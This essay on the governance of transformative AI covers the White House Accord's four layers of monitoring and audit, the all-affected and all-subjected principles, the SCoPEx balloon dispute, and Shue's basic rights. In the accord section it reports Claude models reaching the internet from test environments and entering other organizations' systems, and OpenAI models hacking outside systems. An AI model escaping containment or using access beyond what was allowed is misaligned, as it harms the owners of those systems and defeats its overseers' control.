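# Who should have a say over transformative AI: participation and basic rights in the governance of advanced technology

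## What transformative AI is, and who decides about it now

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society and the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build it. As of December 2026, their executives and a few government officials decide how this work proceeds, and their choices could affect the safety, work and income of nearly everyone alive. Philosophers, lawyers, campaigners and the companies disagree about who else should take part, on what grounds and through which institutions. Some start from the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Others start from basic rights, the rights people need to enjoy any other right.

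### Four terms for advanced AI

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Alongside the rough comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, Karnofsky gave a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of three ways:

- It could do, without human help, all the work of the scientists who develop a technology that brings about such a revolution.
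- It could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages.
- It could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that grows advanced enough to be the main cause of a change on that scale.

Whether an AI is transformative depends on its effects, so a system can qualify while lacking many human abilities. An AI that only generated and tested scientific hypotheses would count if it sped up science enough. The bar is also higher than it may sound, and a technology that reshaped a few industries would fall well short of it. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

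Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do. Definitions vary. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, which requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", with Microsoft, whose AI chief has described AGI as the point where AI matches people at all tasks. Neither definition specifies whether the comparison is with the best person at a task or an average one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the mental abilities of a well-educated person as its standard instead of economic value. The choice of definition can affect who holds money and power. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came with an agreement that Microsoft would not benefit from any AGI that OpenAI built, so a ruling that AGI had arrived would have affected Microsoft's rights.

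Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard. On 29 September 2026, however, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order's term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. The government's term can therefore apply to programs much less capable than people.

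Frontier AI means the most capable models at any given time, which need not be transformative. Rules for AI companies often use this term because it refers to systems that somebody can inspect today.

### The decisions, and the people who make them

A company at the frontier decides whether and how fast to train a more capable model, when to release it, and to whom. By April 2026, some of the most advanced systems were going only to selected commercial customers. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), links this practice to growing unease about concentrated power. The company also decides what values to give the model, sometimes through a model constitution, a written statement of the principles it trains the model to follow. The gains go largely to the company's owners unless a government taxes those gains or the company gives them away.

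*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

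Boards of directors have formal authority over these choices, but executives make many of them. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives can also choose caution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development. In either case, the people who would bear the risk have to rely on the judgment of executives they did not choose and cannot remove.

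In October 2026 Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It began work that month on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) interpret the Chinese government's national AI plan as a strategy to leap ahead of competitors. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, have discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

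Regulators in the European Union and some US states, including California, have binding powers over the same companies. Their laws on frontier models mostly require developers to assess risks, write safety plans and report serious incidents, but they leave developers to decide whether to build the next model. Most other countries have even less influence. As Tallberg and colleagues observe, a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe develop AI, while its long-term consequences will be global.

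### The White House Accord

The clearest recent example of how these decision-makers deal with each other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Despite its title, the agreement is about AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). It followed a run of accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission, as well as similar incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

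The accord commits each company to four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models during training and use for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and for attempts to hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks this too. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text of these commitments.

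The original text of the accord had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the companies and the White House published a timetable, described in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). (The White House statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the accord had xAI.) Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The target for the board committee is softer, because the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the same date, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

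All of this remains voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no legal duty. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company that missed the December deadline would break a public promise to the president, which may hurt a firm that depends on the government's goodwill. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signers accepted that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law, and Amodei called the accord only "a start".

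The American public had no part in the agreement, and many people appear to want more than it offers. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* mentions a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

### Four meanings of "democratizing AI"

AI companies often promise to "democratize" their technology, but they usually mean something other than sharing decisions about it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term.

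Democratizing the *use* of AI means making it cheap and easy for many people to use, as Microsoft promised when it spoke of making AI "accessible to all". Democratizing its *development* means helping more people to build and adapt it. Stability AI did this when it let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world also helped build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratizing *profits* means spreading the money that AI earns, through taxes, a basic income or a promise by the company. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, for example, a company would bind itself to donate a share of its profits if they passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratizing *governance* means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, including those about its use, development and profits.

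These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues point out that few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having an AI tool for discovering drugs, while anyone who had it could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. If the public chose, through a fair procedure, to license the tool to a few laboratories, governance would become more democratic but development less so, because outside programmers could no longer study or modify the model. The reverse also happens. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended the release of Stable Diffusion by warning against an unelected body controlling a powerful technology, but his own unelected company made the decision to release the model.

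Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, because wide access to AI, or to its profits, is good when it matches the interests and values of the people it will affect, and some public process has to find out what those are. They add that the purpose of this process is legitimacy more than agreement, and by legitimacy they mean general acceptance that the procedure was fair and well considered. In political philosophy the word usually means something stronger, that the decision-maker has the right to decide. The difference matters here because people may accept a company's decisions out of habit, or because they see no alternative, even if the company never had the right to make them. Legitimacy in the stronger sense is also separate from the quality of the decision, since an expert committee may choose well without any right to choose, and an elected parliament may have that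 right and choose badly.

### From consultation to veto

A say is any real influence on a decision. Its weakest form is consultation, in which the decision-maker asks for views but remains free to ignore them. IHRB describes this in disputes over the data centres that run AI, where residents facing higher electricity bills and strained water supplies report that companies consulted them and then carried on as before. Another weakness, which Seger and colleagues stress, is that respondents to open consultations select themselves, so their views may differ a good deal from those of the population.

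A citizens' assembly is meant to solve that second problem. The organizers draw members by lot so that the group mirrors a population, and the members hear experts, deliberate and make recommendations. This gives the recommendations a better claim to represent the public, but a government or company can still shelve them unless it has bound itself in advance to follow them.

Negotiation can produce enforceable commitments. In a community benefit agreement, a developer makes such commitments to local people, for example on jobs or pollution, usually in return for their support. IHRB favours these agreements but concedes that they depend on bargaining power, which poor communities often lack. Voting goes further because the count decides the outcome, but each person's influence depends on whether votes are allocated per person, per country or per share of stock. Allocating votes by share gives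 the rich more of them, and shares also entitle their owners to part of the profits.

A veto lets its holder stop a decision but not choose what happens instead, and if very many people each held one, almost nothing could go ahead. The right to challenge a decision in court lets even one person force a powerful company or government to respond, but the challenge usually comes after the decision, so it is little help if the harm is irreversible.

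How much influence people have over a decision is largely separate from how many of them have a say. A million people may submit comments on a website and change nothing, while one minister with a veto can halt a project.

### Three questions for any arrangement

Asking the same three questions about each arrangement makes it easier to compare ones as different as a citizens' panel, a treaty and a share offering.

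The people who have a say over transformative AI may be everyone in the world, the citizens of one country, a sample of those citizens, or investors. Under the White House Accord, they are a president and six company leaders. American voters are represented only through the president they elected, and everyone else in the world is not represented.

*How much can it change?* An arrangement may cover decisions as large as whether to train a more capable model at all, or only details of how a finished product behaves. The accord covers how companies check their models. It does not change the pace of development, the models' values or how profits are divided.

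*Does it protect people's security and subsistence?* Security is protection from violence and other threats to life and body. Subsistence is minimal economic security: adequate food, clothing and shelter, clean air and water, and basic preventive health care. The philosopher Henry Shue counts both as basic rights. This is a separate question because a process that includes everyone can still produce a decision that leaves some people in danger or without an income. The accord addresses security through controls on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical threats, but nobody outside the companies can enforce those controls. None of its four layers deals with subsistence, or with what happens to people whose jobs AI takes over.

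## Who counts as affected: the case of a private geoengineering project

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), a billionaire in Texas decides to cool the planet without asking anyone. He builds an enormous gun and fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it reflects some sunlight back into space. Some regions get a milder climate and some coasts escape flooding, while other places suffer worse storms. Texas does not care to stop him and the federal government is too dysfunctional to try, so foreign governments send spies and, in one case, soldiers.

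In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) use the story to ask whether approval by a country's own citizens is enough when a decision also affects people elsewhere. This is a harder question than whether Washington should have regulated the gun. Suppose the United States were well governed, and its citizens expected to gain from a cooler planet and supported the project. By the usual standard, the decision would be democratic because the citizens of the country where it was made approved of it. But people in the countries with worse storms would still have had no part in it.

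### The all-affected principle

Under the all-affected principle, those people should have been able to influence the project because it affected them. The idea goes back to a maxim in the sixth-century Code of the Roman emperor Justinian that all must approve what touches all alike. This began as a rule of private law for guardians who shared responsibility for one ward, and medieval rulers later borrowed it when they summoned parliaments. The Roman maxim was more demanding than the modern principle because requiring everyone's approval gives each person a veto, whereas influence can be as slight as a hearing.

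The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern form in 1970, writing that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and saw it in slogans such as "No taxation without representation". He also saw problems with it. A city's school policy may affect three residents in the same way while its zoning rules affect them very differently, so perhaps two of them should vote on one matter but not the other. People who pay more tax might claim more influence, since they have more at stake. And Dahl found some wisdom in a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

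Fung and Gray suggest that these awkward results may be strengths. The effects of pollution, trade and large companies' decisions now cross borders so easily that a theory of democracy confined to the citizens of one state leaves out many of the people affected.

### Choices that give the principle content

The principle has little practical force until someone specifies which organizations it covers. Dahl had governments in mind, but many later writers include companies, charities and rich individuals. Fung and Gray describe how the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation spent some $100 million on AIDS treatment in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose steeply, and some critics blame the foundation's high pay for drawing doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. Patients who lost out had no vote on the foundation's plans and few other ways to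 influence them. A principle limited to governments would not cover the foundation, and it would apply to Stephenson's billionaire only indirectly, through a government that was not paying attention.

The principle must also specify what counts as a decision. A board's vote clearly does, but some writers would also include the background conditions that keep certain options off the agenda, and these can matter more than the vote. If no AI company ever considers a slower schedule, nobody decides against it, and there is no meeting where anyone could object.

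Fung and Gray count votes, hearings, protests and union bargaining as kinds of influence. They also include a passive kind, in which the law requires decision-makers to examine how their plans would affect people who take no part themselves.

Everyone whose stake passes some threshold might have equal influence, or influence might grow with the stake. Parent–teacher associations roughly follow the second idea, since they admit the people with most at stake in a school and leave out the rest of the neighbourhood. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* compares several ways to weight votes. One makes each person's vote on a decision proportionate to how much it affects them, relative to its effect on others. Another, from Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. Given 100 points, a translator might put 60 on a decision about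 AI in translation and none on one about spaceflight. Proportional voting requires an official to measure everyone's stakes. Equal totals avoid that, but they do little for a poor person to whom many decisions matter greatly at once.

The last choice is between actual and possible effects, and it turns out to have the largest consequences.

### Goodin's argument for a worldwide electorate

The political philosopher Goodin argued in 2007 that it is circular to count only the people whom a decision actually affects. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, reconstructs the argument with a choice between two options. These might be a bridge that would change only Anna's life and a clinic that would change only Ben's. If actual effects decide who may vote, then Anna alone was entitled to vote if the bridge wins, and Ben alone if the clinic wins, so nobody can know who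 the voters are until the vote is over. The obvious fix is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect, so that both Anna and Ben vote.

However, this repair is hard to limit. Somebody chose to put a bridge and a clinic on the ballot, but the same money could have paid for a school in another town or vaccines on another continent. The people who would have gained from those alternatives are possibly affected too, so they have a claim to vote, including on which proposals reach the ballot. Because almost any money or labor could be used almost anywhere, Goodin concluded that the principle supports giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He accepted that this was impractical and proposed looking for the closest workable arrangement.

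Lagerspetz doubts that "closest" has a clear meaning here. If all of humanity cannot vote on some matter, it does not follow that the next largest group, such as a whole state, should vote on it instead of a village. The reasons against a world vote may also be reasons against a national one. Many people adopted the principle because they hoped it would show where to draw boundaries between electorates, but on Goodin's reading it justifies no such boundaries.

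Goodin also thought that including too many people does no harm, because voters with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz tests this with a decision that affects 1,000 people but on which another million may vote. He objects that outsiders actually vote on prejudices, mistakes and dislike of how others live. If just 50.1% of the million vote against the affected group, their majority of 2,000 outvotes the group even when it is unanimous. Random voting would also be a problem, because a million random votes rarely split evenly. If the affected group divided 600 to 400, its majority would get its way only about 58% of the time.

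Goodin later reached a similar conclusion without relying on every conceivable use of a dollar. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) argues that people who live near each other vote together because neighbours used to be the people they were sure to have frequent, deep and wide-ranging dealings with. Distance mattered only as a rough guide to those dealings. People now have such dealings across oceans, so the same reason supports giving some foreigners a vote, if only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. This proposal is more modest, and it makes who should vote partly a matter of evidence.

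### Being subject to an authority's rules

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who must obey an authority's rules. Olympe de Gouges relied on this idea during the French Revolution when she argued that if women had the right to mount the scaffold, they should also have the right to enter the legislature. She thought women deserved a say because they lived under the law, whatever its effects on any one of them.

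The two principles include different people. Lagerspetz observes that many Finnish laws bind him although, as an academic with little property, he could neither obey nor break them. A foreign government that dumps its surplus crops on the world market may ruin farmers who have no duty to obey it.

Goodin points out that the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote on a law to everyone bound by it, would also give votes to a great many foreigners, because states claim the right to prosecute anyone in the world who counterfeits their currency or plans certain acts of terrorism. The list of voters is therefore not as short or clear as it first seems.

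Another complaint is that the all-subjected principle is too narrow. Warren (2024) argues in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* that even powerful states no longer control everything that matters for their citizens' self-government, so a principle about state power leaves out much of what people need a say over. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, would reconcile the two principles by treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one, since being bound by a law is one way a decision can affect a person.

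### Indeterminacy, unworkability and membership

One common objection to the all-affected principle is that nobody can list everyone a decision affects. Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, notes that the effects of a decision include unintended ones and continue for an unknown number of generations. Somebody would have to decide who is affected, somebody else would have to decide who makes that decision, and so on without end. In practice, the people who already hold power would probably decide who counts as affected.

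Gould narrows the claim. A decision gives outsiders a right to "democratic input" when it could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights, by which she means the conditions of any human life at all. Henry Shue's somewhat different list of basic rights includes participation itself. Input may mean a hearing, or a full vote where outsiders have more at stake than the decision-makers. Gould insists that the decision-makers hear from these people directly, because imagining their interests is not enough. Someone must still judge which effects are serious, so the regress does not quite disappear. But mistakes about who deserves a hearing are much easier to correct than mistakes about who belongs to the electorate.

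Critics also call the principle unworkable because each person would have almost no influence in a world electorate, and no institution could hold a global vote on every decision with foreign effects. Warren replies that these problems arise only if being affected in any way entitles a person to an equal vote. He would limit the principle to people's essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives, and would use many forms of influence besides voting, such as public argument, advocacy groups and the right to bring a legal claim. Separate bodies could deal with trade, migration or food security. Some already exist as United Nations agencies and treaty organizations, though they are not very democratic.

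Warren uses the same limit to answer an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Several people may want to marry someone who loves another person, and the choice affects them all, but none of them should get a vote on it. Warren says that such a vote would override the interest in governing one's own life that democracy should protect. This seems right, but it means that who gets a say depends much more on which interests are judged essential than on who is affected.

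The objection from membership concerns the value of belonging to a self-governing group. Anna Stilz, whose arguments Fung and Gray summarize, holds that self-determination begins with people who share values and priorities, and that a group no longer governs itself if outsiders who do not share them can vote on its decisions. She adds that votes do not reliably protect important interests. The Navajo, for example, have full voting rights in the United States but can be outvoted by a much larger majority.

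Warren answers that democracy exists for the sake of individuals, so a state cannot appeal to its own autonomy to justify harming people outside it. Laura Valentini takes a position in between. She lived in Britain as a non-citizen during the referendum on leaving the European Union and could not vote. She believes she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country. Being affected would not, in her view, have been enough. Stilz's argument is much stronger against giving outsiders votes than against letting them speak, since a group can listen to outsiders and still decide for itself.

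### Two principles and one model release

Suppose an American company is about to release a frontier model that is better than any earlier one at writing software, finding security flaws and designing drugs. The two principles differ on who should have a say.

| Person | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|
| A voter in Ohio whose life would hardly change | A weak claim | A vote on the US laws that govern the release |
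| A programmer in Manila who could lose most of her clients | A strong claim | No claim, unless a US law binds her |
| A patient in Nairobi whose hospital hackers could disable with the model's help | A strong claim | No claim, unless a US law binds him |
| A patient in Lima whom a new drug might save | A strong claim, probably in favour of release | No claim, unless a US law binds her |

The two principles also differ on where a person should direct a claim to a say. Under the all-subjected principle, a company that releases a product owes outsiders no say, because the release does not impose a binding rule on them. The company does bind its customers through terms of use, but they can leave. On this view, the public should have influence through the law that permits or forbids the release, and only people under that law have a claim to shape it. Versions of the all-affected principle that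 extend to companies apply to the release itself.

A law with worldwide reach illustrates the difference. If Congress made it a crime for anyone anywhere to use the model to attack a hospital, the patient in Nairobi would be subject to that law and would gain a claim to influence it. He could then have a say in how an attack is punished, but not in the release that made the attack possible. This is a serious gap for a technology whose dangers spread through copying and misuse.

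The all-affected principle is also difficult to apply, because delay affects people too. The patient in Lima may die if the company waits. Lagerspetz takes it as clear that only harms create a right to participate, but the two patients would dispute whether a delayed cure counts as a harm. Gould's version is probably the most usable here, although it would not settle whom the company should believe. Under it, the company would have to hear, before the release, from people whose lives or livelihoods the model could put at serious risk, and arguably from people who urgently need its benefits.

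### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

A dispute over cooling the planet shows how such claims work when no institution exists to receive them. Frank Keutsch and David Keith of Harvard University planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. Keutsch's group, which ran the project, intended to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, most likely calcium carbonate, which is commonly used in toothpaste. Instruments would then measure how the particles behaved in a plume about a kilometre long. The researchers wanted better data for the computer models used to estimate the risks and benefits of dimming the sun.

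First they needed to test the balloon's steering, power and communications. They scheduled a test flight for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, which would have released no particles. They chose Sweden for largely practical reasons, since the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation could launch that summer and no American operator could.

Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people who live in northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. The project had not consulted them. The Saami Council represents Saami organizations in all four countries. According to Oksanen's *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), the Council heard about the flight that February from the Indigenous Environmental Network, a campaign group that had organized against an earlier planned flight in Arizona.

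On 24 February 2021 the Saami Council wrote to the committee that Harvard had set up to advise on the experiment. The leaders of the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and Friends of the Earth Sweden also signed the letter, as did a programme manager at Greenpeace Sweden. The letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), objects to the technology itself. The signatories feared that it could damage weather patterns and the food and water of billions of people, reduce the pressure to cut emissions, and cause a dangerous shock if the world came to rely on the particles and then stopped releasing them. They also objected to how the decision was made. As they understood it, the researchers had talked to neither the Swedish government nor the Saami, and Harvard had filled its advisory committee almost entirely with US citizens and residents. They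 wanted the work to stop unless there was "full, global consensus on its acceptability".

The Swedish Space Corporation, the launch company, defended the flight as a technical test in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), but called it off at the end of March. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reported that Harvard's own committee had recommended waiting until the researchers engaged with Swedish society, and wanted to examine what the project meant for the Saami. The Saami Council then organized a letter, signed by more than 30 Indigenous organizations, asking Harvard to end the whole project.

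The balloon never flew. In August 2023 the researchers told the committee that they had suspended work, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch had given up the experiment. The university's official statement, Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, gives no reason. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. The link between the protest and the cancelled flight of 2021 is fairly clear, but other causes may have contributed to the end of the project three years later.

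An empty balloon would have affected the Saami no more than the hundreds of other scientific balloons that go up each year. The Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down* accepts that even the later release of particles might have little or no local impact, but objects that the tests would help to legitimize the technology. Much like Goodin's claim, this objection is based on the possible effects of a small decision. The researchers divided the project into steps and described the first as harmless, while their opponents objected to the first step because of the last one it could lead to. AI developers and their critics could have the same argument over a single training run.

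The Saami also had their own basis for a say. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, governments should seek Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent to projects that affect their lands. They hold this right as a people with a territory, whether or not they have more at stake than anyone else. A farmer in Bangladesh might gain or lose far more from dimming the sun, but the balloon was not going to take off there, so nobody asked for the farmer's view. A demand for global consensus would not have helped such people much either, because it gives every country a veto, including over research that the most endangered countries might want.

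Consultation can lead to a different result. Oksanen contrasts SCoPEx with a cloud-brightening experiment at the Great Barrier Reef, which went ahead after the researchers obtained the local Indigenous organization's consent and took one of its observers along. In Haida Gwaii, off western Canada, consent was less straightforward. One of two band councils approved an experiment that added iron to the ocean, but many Haida people later said that the council had not spoken for them. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard or centralized rules, set before research begins, could reduce such tensions.

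### Future people

Unlike the Saami, people who do not exist yet cannot write letters, although decisions about the climate or advanced AI may shape their lives more than anyone else's. Lagerspetz concludes that the all-affected principle does not cover them, because it grants a right to take part and they cannot use it. A government could appoint someone to defend their interests, but future people could not choose or dismiss that person. Lagerspetz therefore regards the appointment as something that might improve the government's decisions, not as something future people have a right to.

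Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, excludes distant generations because present people cannot affect them. A familiar puzzle in philosophy supports a similar conclusion. A large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two the people alive are different from those who would otherwise have existed. None of them can say that another policy would have made their own life better, because under that policy they would never have existed. Most people still think it would be wrong to leave them a ruined planet. If they are right, it must be wrong for some reason other than harm to particular individuals, and a principle about affected individuals is a poor guide to that reason.

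Some governments have appointed representatives for future generations. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review the work of public bodies and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. Hungary created a stronger parliamentary commissioner in 2008, then downgraded the post to deputy ombudsman a few years later. Future people could not protest the change, which is the basic weakness of any office that acts for them. A world citizens' assembly would have the same limitation, since its lottery can draw only from people alive today.

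Another approach is to include their interests, and those of everyone else at risk, in the standards for a good outcome. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask what governments should care about more than they do now if superintelligence is coming. They look for changes in emphasis that people with very different values could accept, rather than assuming one moral theory, and sort these changes under four headings.

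| Heading | What superintelligence might bring | What governance should aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous gains, but also human extinction or a reckless race | Timely progress towards safe superintelligence, effective safety techniques, drastic measures if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe, and little turmoil |
| Allocation | Risks to people who never agreed to them, and large shifts in wealth and power | Benefits for everyone at risk, support for widely accepted aims that would cost a tiny share of resources, and enough continuity to limit concentration |
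| Population | Digital minds that are cheap to copy | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds, and coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Unfamiliar technical problems at great speed | Wisdom and technical understanding, quick decisions or a slower pace of AI, and rules that can adapt |

In discussing allocation, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, she bears part of the risk, so fairness requires that she also get part of the benefit. They calculate that a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size could give everyone $40,000 a year using 5% of its output. This argument entitles the girl to a payment because she is affected, but it gives her no say in whether to take the risk, and the payment is worth nothing to her if the project kills her.

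Bostrom and colleagues' standards for the process may even count against giving the girl a say. It is hard to make decisions quickly while consulting eight billion people, although their paper allows for slowing AI down so that ordinary deliberation can keep up. They also suggest that superintelligence could weaken two common reasons for political participation. People's votes and opinions supply information and make sure that decisions reflect their interests, but a sufficiently capable AI might predict those votes and opinions. Participation might still be valuable in itself. Prediction could also serve these two purposes only if it were honest and the people in control of the AI acted on it. Until someone can check both conditions, having a say gives the girl protection that a forecast of her preferences does not provide.

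Later generations get less attention in this scheme. The promise of universal benefit covers people alive during the transition and anyone the transition could harm. In this scheme, people born long afterwards matter mainly because a good transition would let civilization reach its full potential. Nobody in the process is assigned to represent them.

### AI systems

Laws and company policies also affect AI systems themselves, for example when a developer deletes a model. But decisions affect trees and thermostats too, so defenders of the all-affected principle usually give a say only to beings with certain kinds of interests, such as those that come from being able to feel pleasure or pain. On that view, an AI would have a claim only if it were conscious, and there is no agreed test for whether an AI is conscious.

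Under the all-subjected principle, whether an AI system should have a say depends on whether the law binds it. A legislature can easily meet a minimal version of this condition, because it can make almost anything a legal person, as New Zealand has done with a river. A more demanding version requires the system to be able to understand rules, comply with them and judge whether the authority behind them is legitimate. An AI might be able to do some or all of this without feeling anything.

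An AI could therefore pass one test and fail the other. Like an animal, a conscious AI that could not reason about laws would have interests that deserve protection but would be unable to vote. An AI that reasoned well about laws but felt nothing could vote, though it would have no welfare of its own for the vote to protect. It seems reasonable to require both capacities before giving an AI a vote, and only the capacity for feeling before protecting it from cruelty. Bostrom and colleagues stress the need for protection because developers may accidentally create large numbers of sentient systems during training, and these might have no voice or face to show distress.

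An AI with a perfect claim to vote would still create a problem that human voters don't, because it could copy itself. If one digital voter became two after a day and the number kept doubling daily, the copies would outnumber ten million human voters in 24 days, and they might all vote the same way. Bostrom and colleagues see three ways a democracy could respond. It could deny equal votes to some beings whose minds are equivalent to human ones, restrict the creation of new voters, or accept that political power will go to whoever can pay for the most copies.

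One version of unequal voting would give today's voters and their children a fixed number of votes to share with any beings they create. Someone who made a digital copy of themselves would split one vote with it, so copying would not gain them extra votes. Human families would also have to divide their votes among their children, and a mind that a company built would presumably inherit none.

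## Henry Shue's argument that security, subsistence and participation are basic rights

Under the all-affected principle, a person's claim to a say depends on how a decision affects them. The American philosopher Henry Shue defended a similar claim in *Basic Rights* (1980), a book about foreign policy, by asking what people need before they can enjoy any right. In 1977 the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, had listed food, shelter, health care and education among human rights, but Shue thought the State Department still ranked political rights such as voting above them. Shue argued that security and subsistence are just as fundamental as political rights, because nobody can enjoy any other right without them. He used the same reasoning to defend a right to participate in controlling the institutions that provide security and subsistence.

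### A right as a guarantee

For Shue, a right is a justified demand that society guarantee a person's actual enjoyment of something, such as food, safety or free speech, against standard threats. Because the demand is justified, the person can insist on it and owes nobody gratitude when others meet it. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, explains that "enjoying a right" is shorthand for enjoying the thing itself *as* a right, which is possible only under suitable institutions. For example, a woman who has never been attacked might live in a town without police or courts. She is safe, but she does not enjoy safety as a right, since nothing would stop an attacker tomorrow and nobody would have to help her afterwards.

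No society can protect people from everything, so the guarantee covers only standard threats, such as robbery but not meteorite strikes. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, quotes Shue's description of standard threats as "common, or ordinary, and serious but remediable". The list can change as some dangers become more common and people find remedies for others.

### The argument step by step

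Shue's argument that security and subsistence are basic rights runs roughly as follows:

1. People have at least one right, such as the right to hold public meetings.
2. If people have a right to something, they also have a right to whatever they need in order to enjoy it as a right.
3. Nobody can enjoy anything as a right without a guarantee of security.
4. Nobody can enjoy anything as a right without a guarantee of subsistence.
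5. Therefore everyone has a right to security and a right to subsistence.

Shue's argument starts by assuming that people have at least one right. Kiper (2011), in *Henry Shue on Basic Rights*, considers this a strength and compares it to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's argument that if there is any natural right, there is an equal right of everyone to be free. Someone who rejects all rights can ignore Shue, but anyone who accepts even one has to answer the rest of his argument. As Tomalty observes, most opponents of a right to subsistence accept other rights, such as the right not to be tortured.

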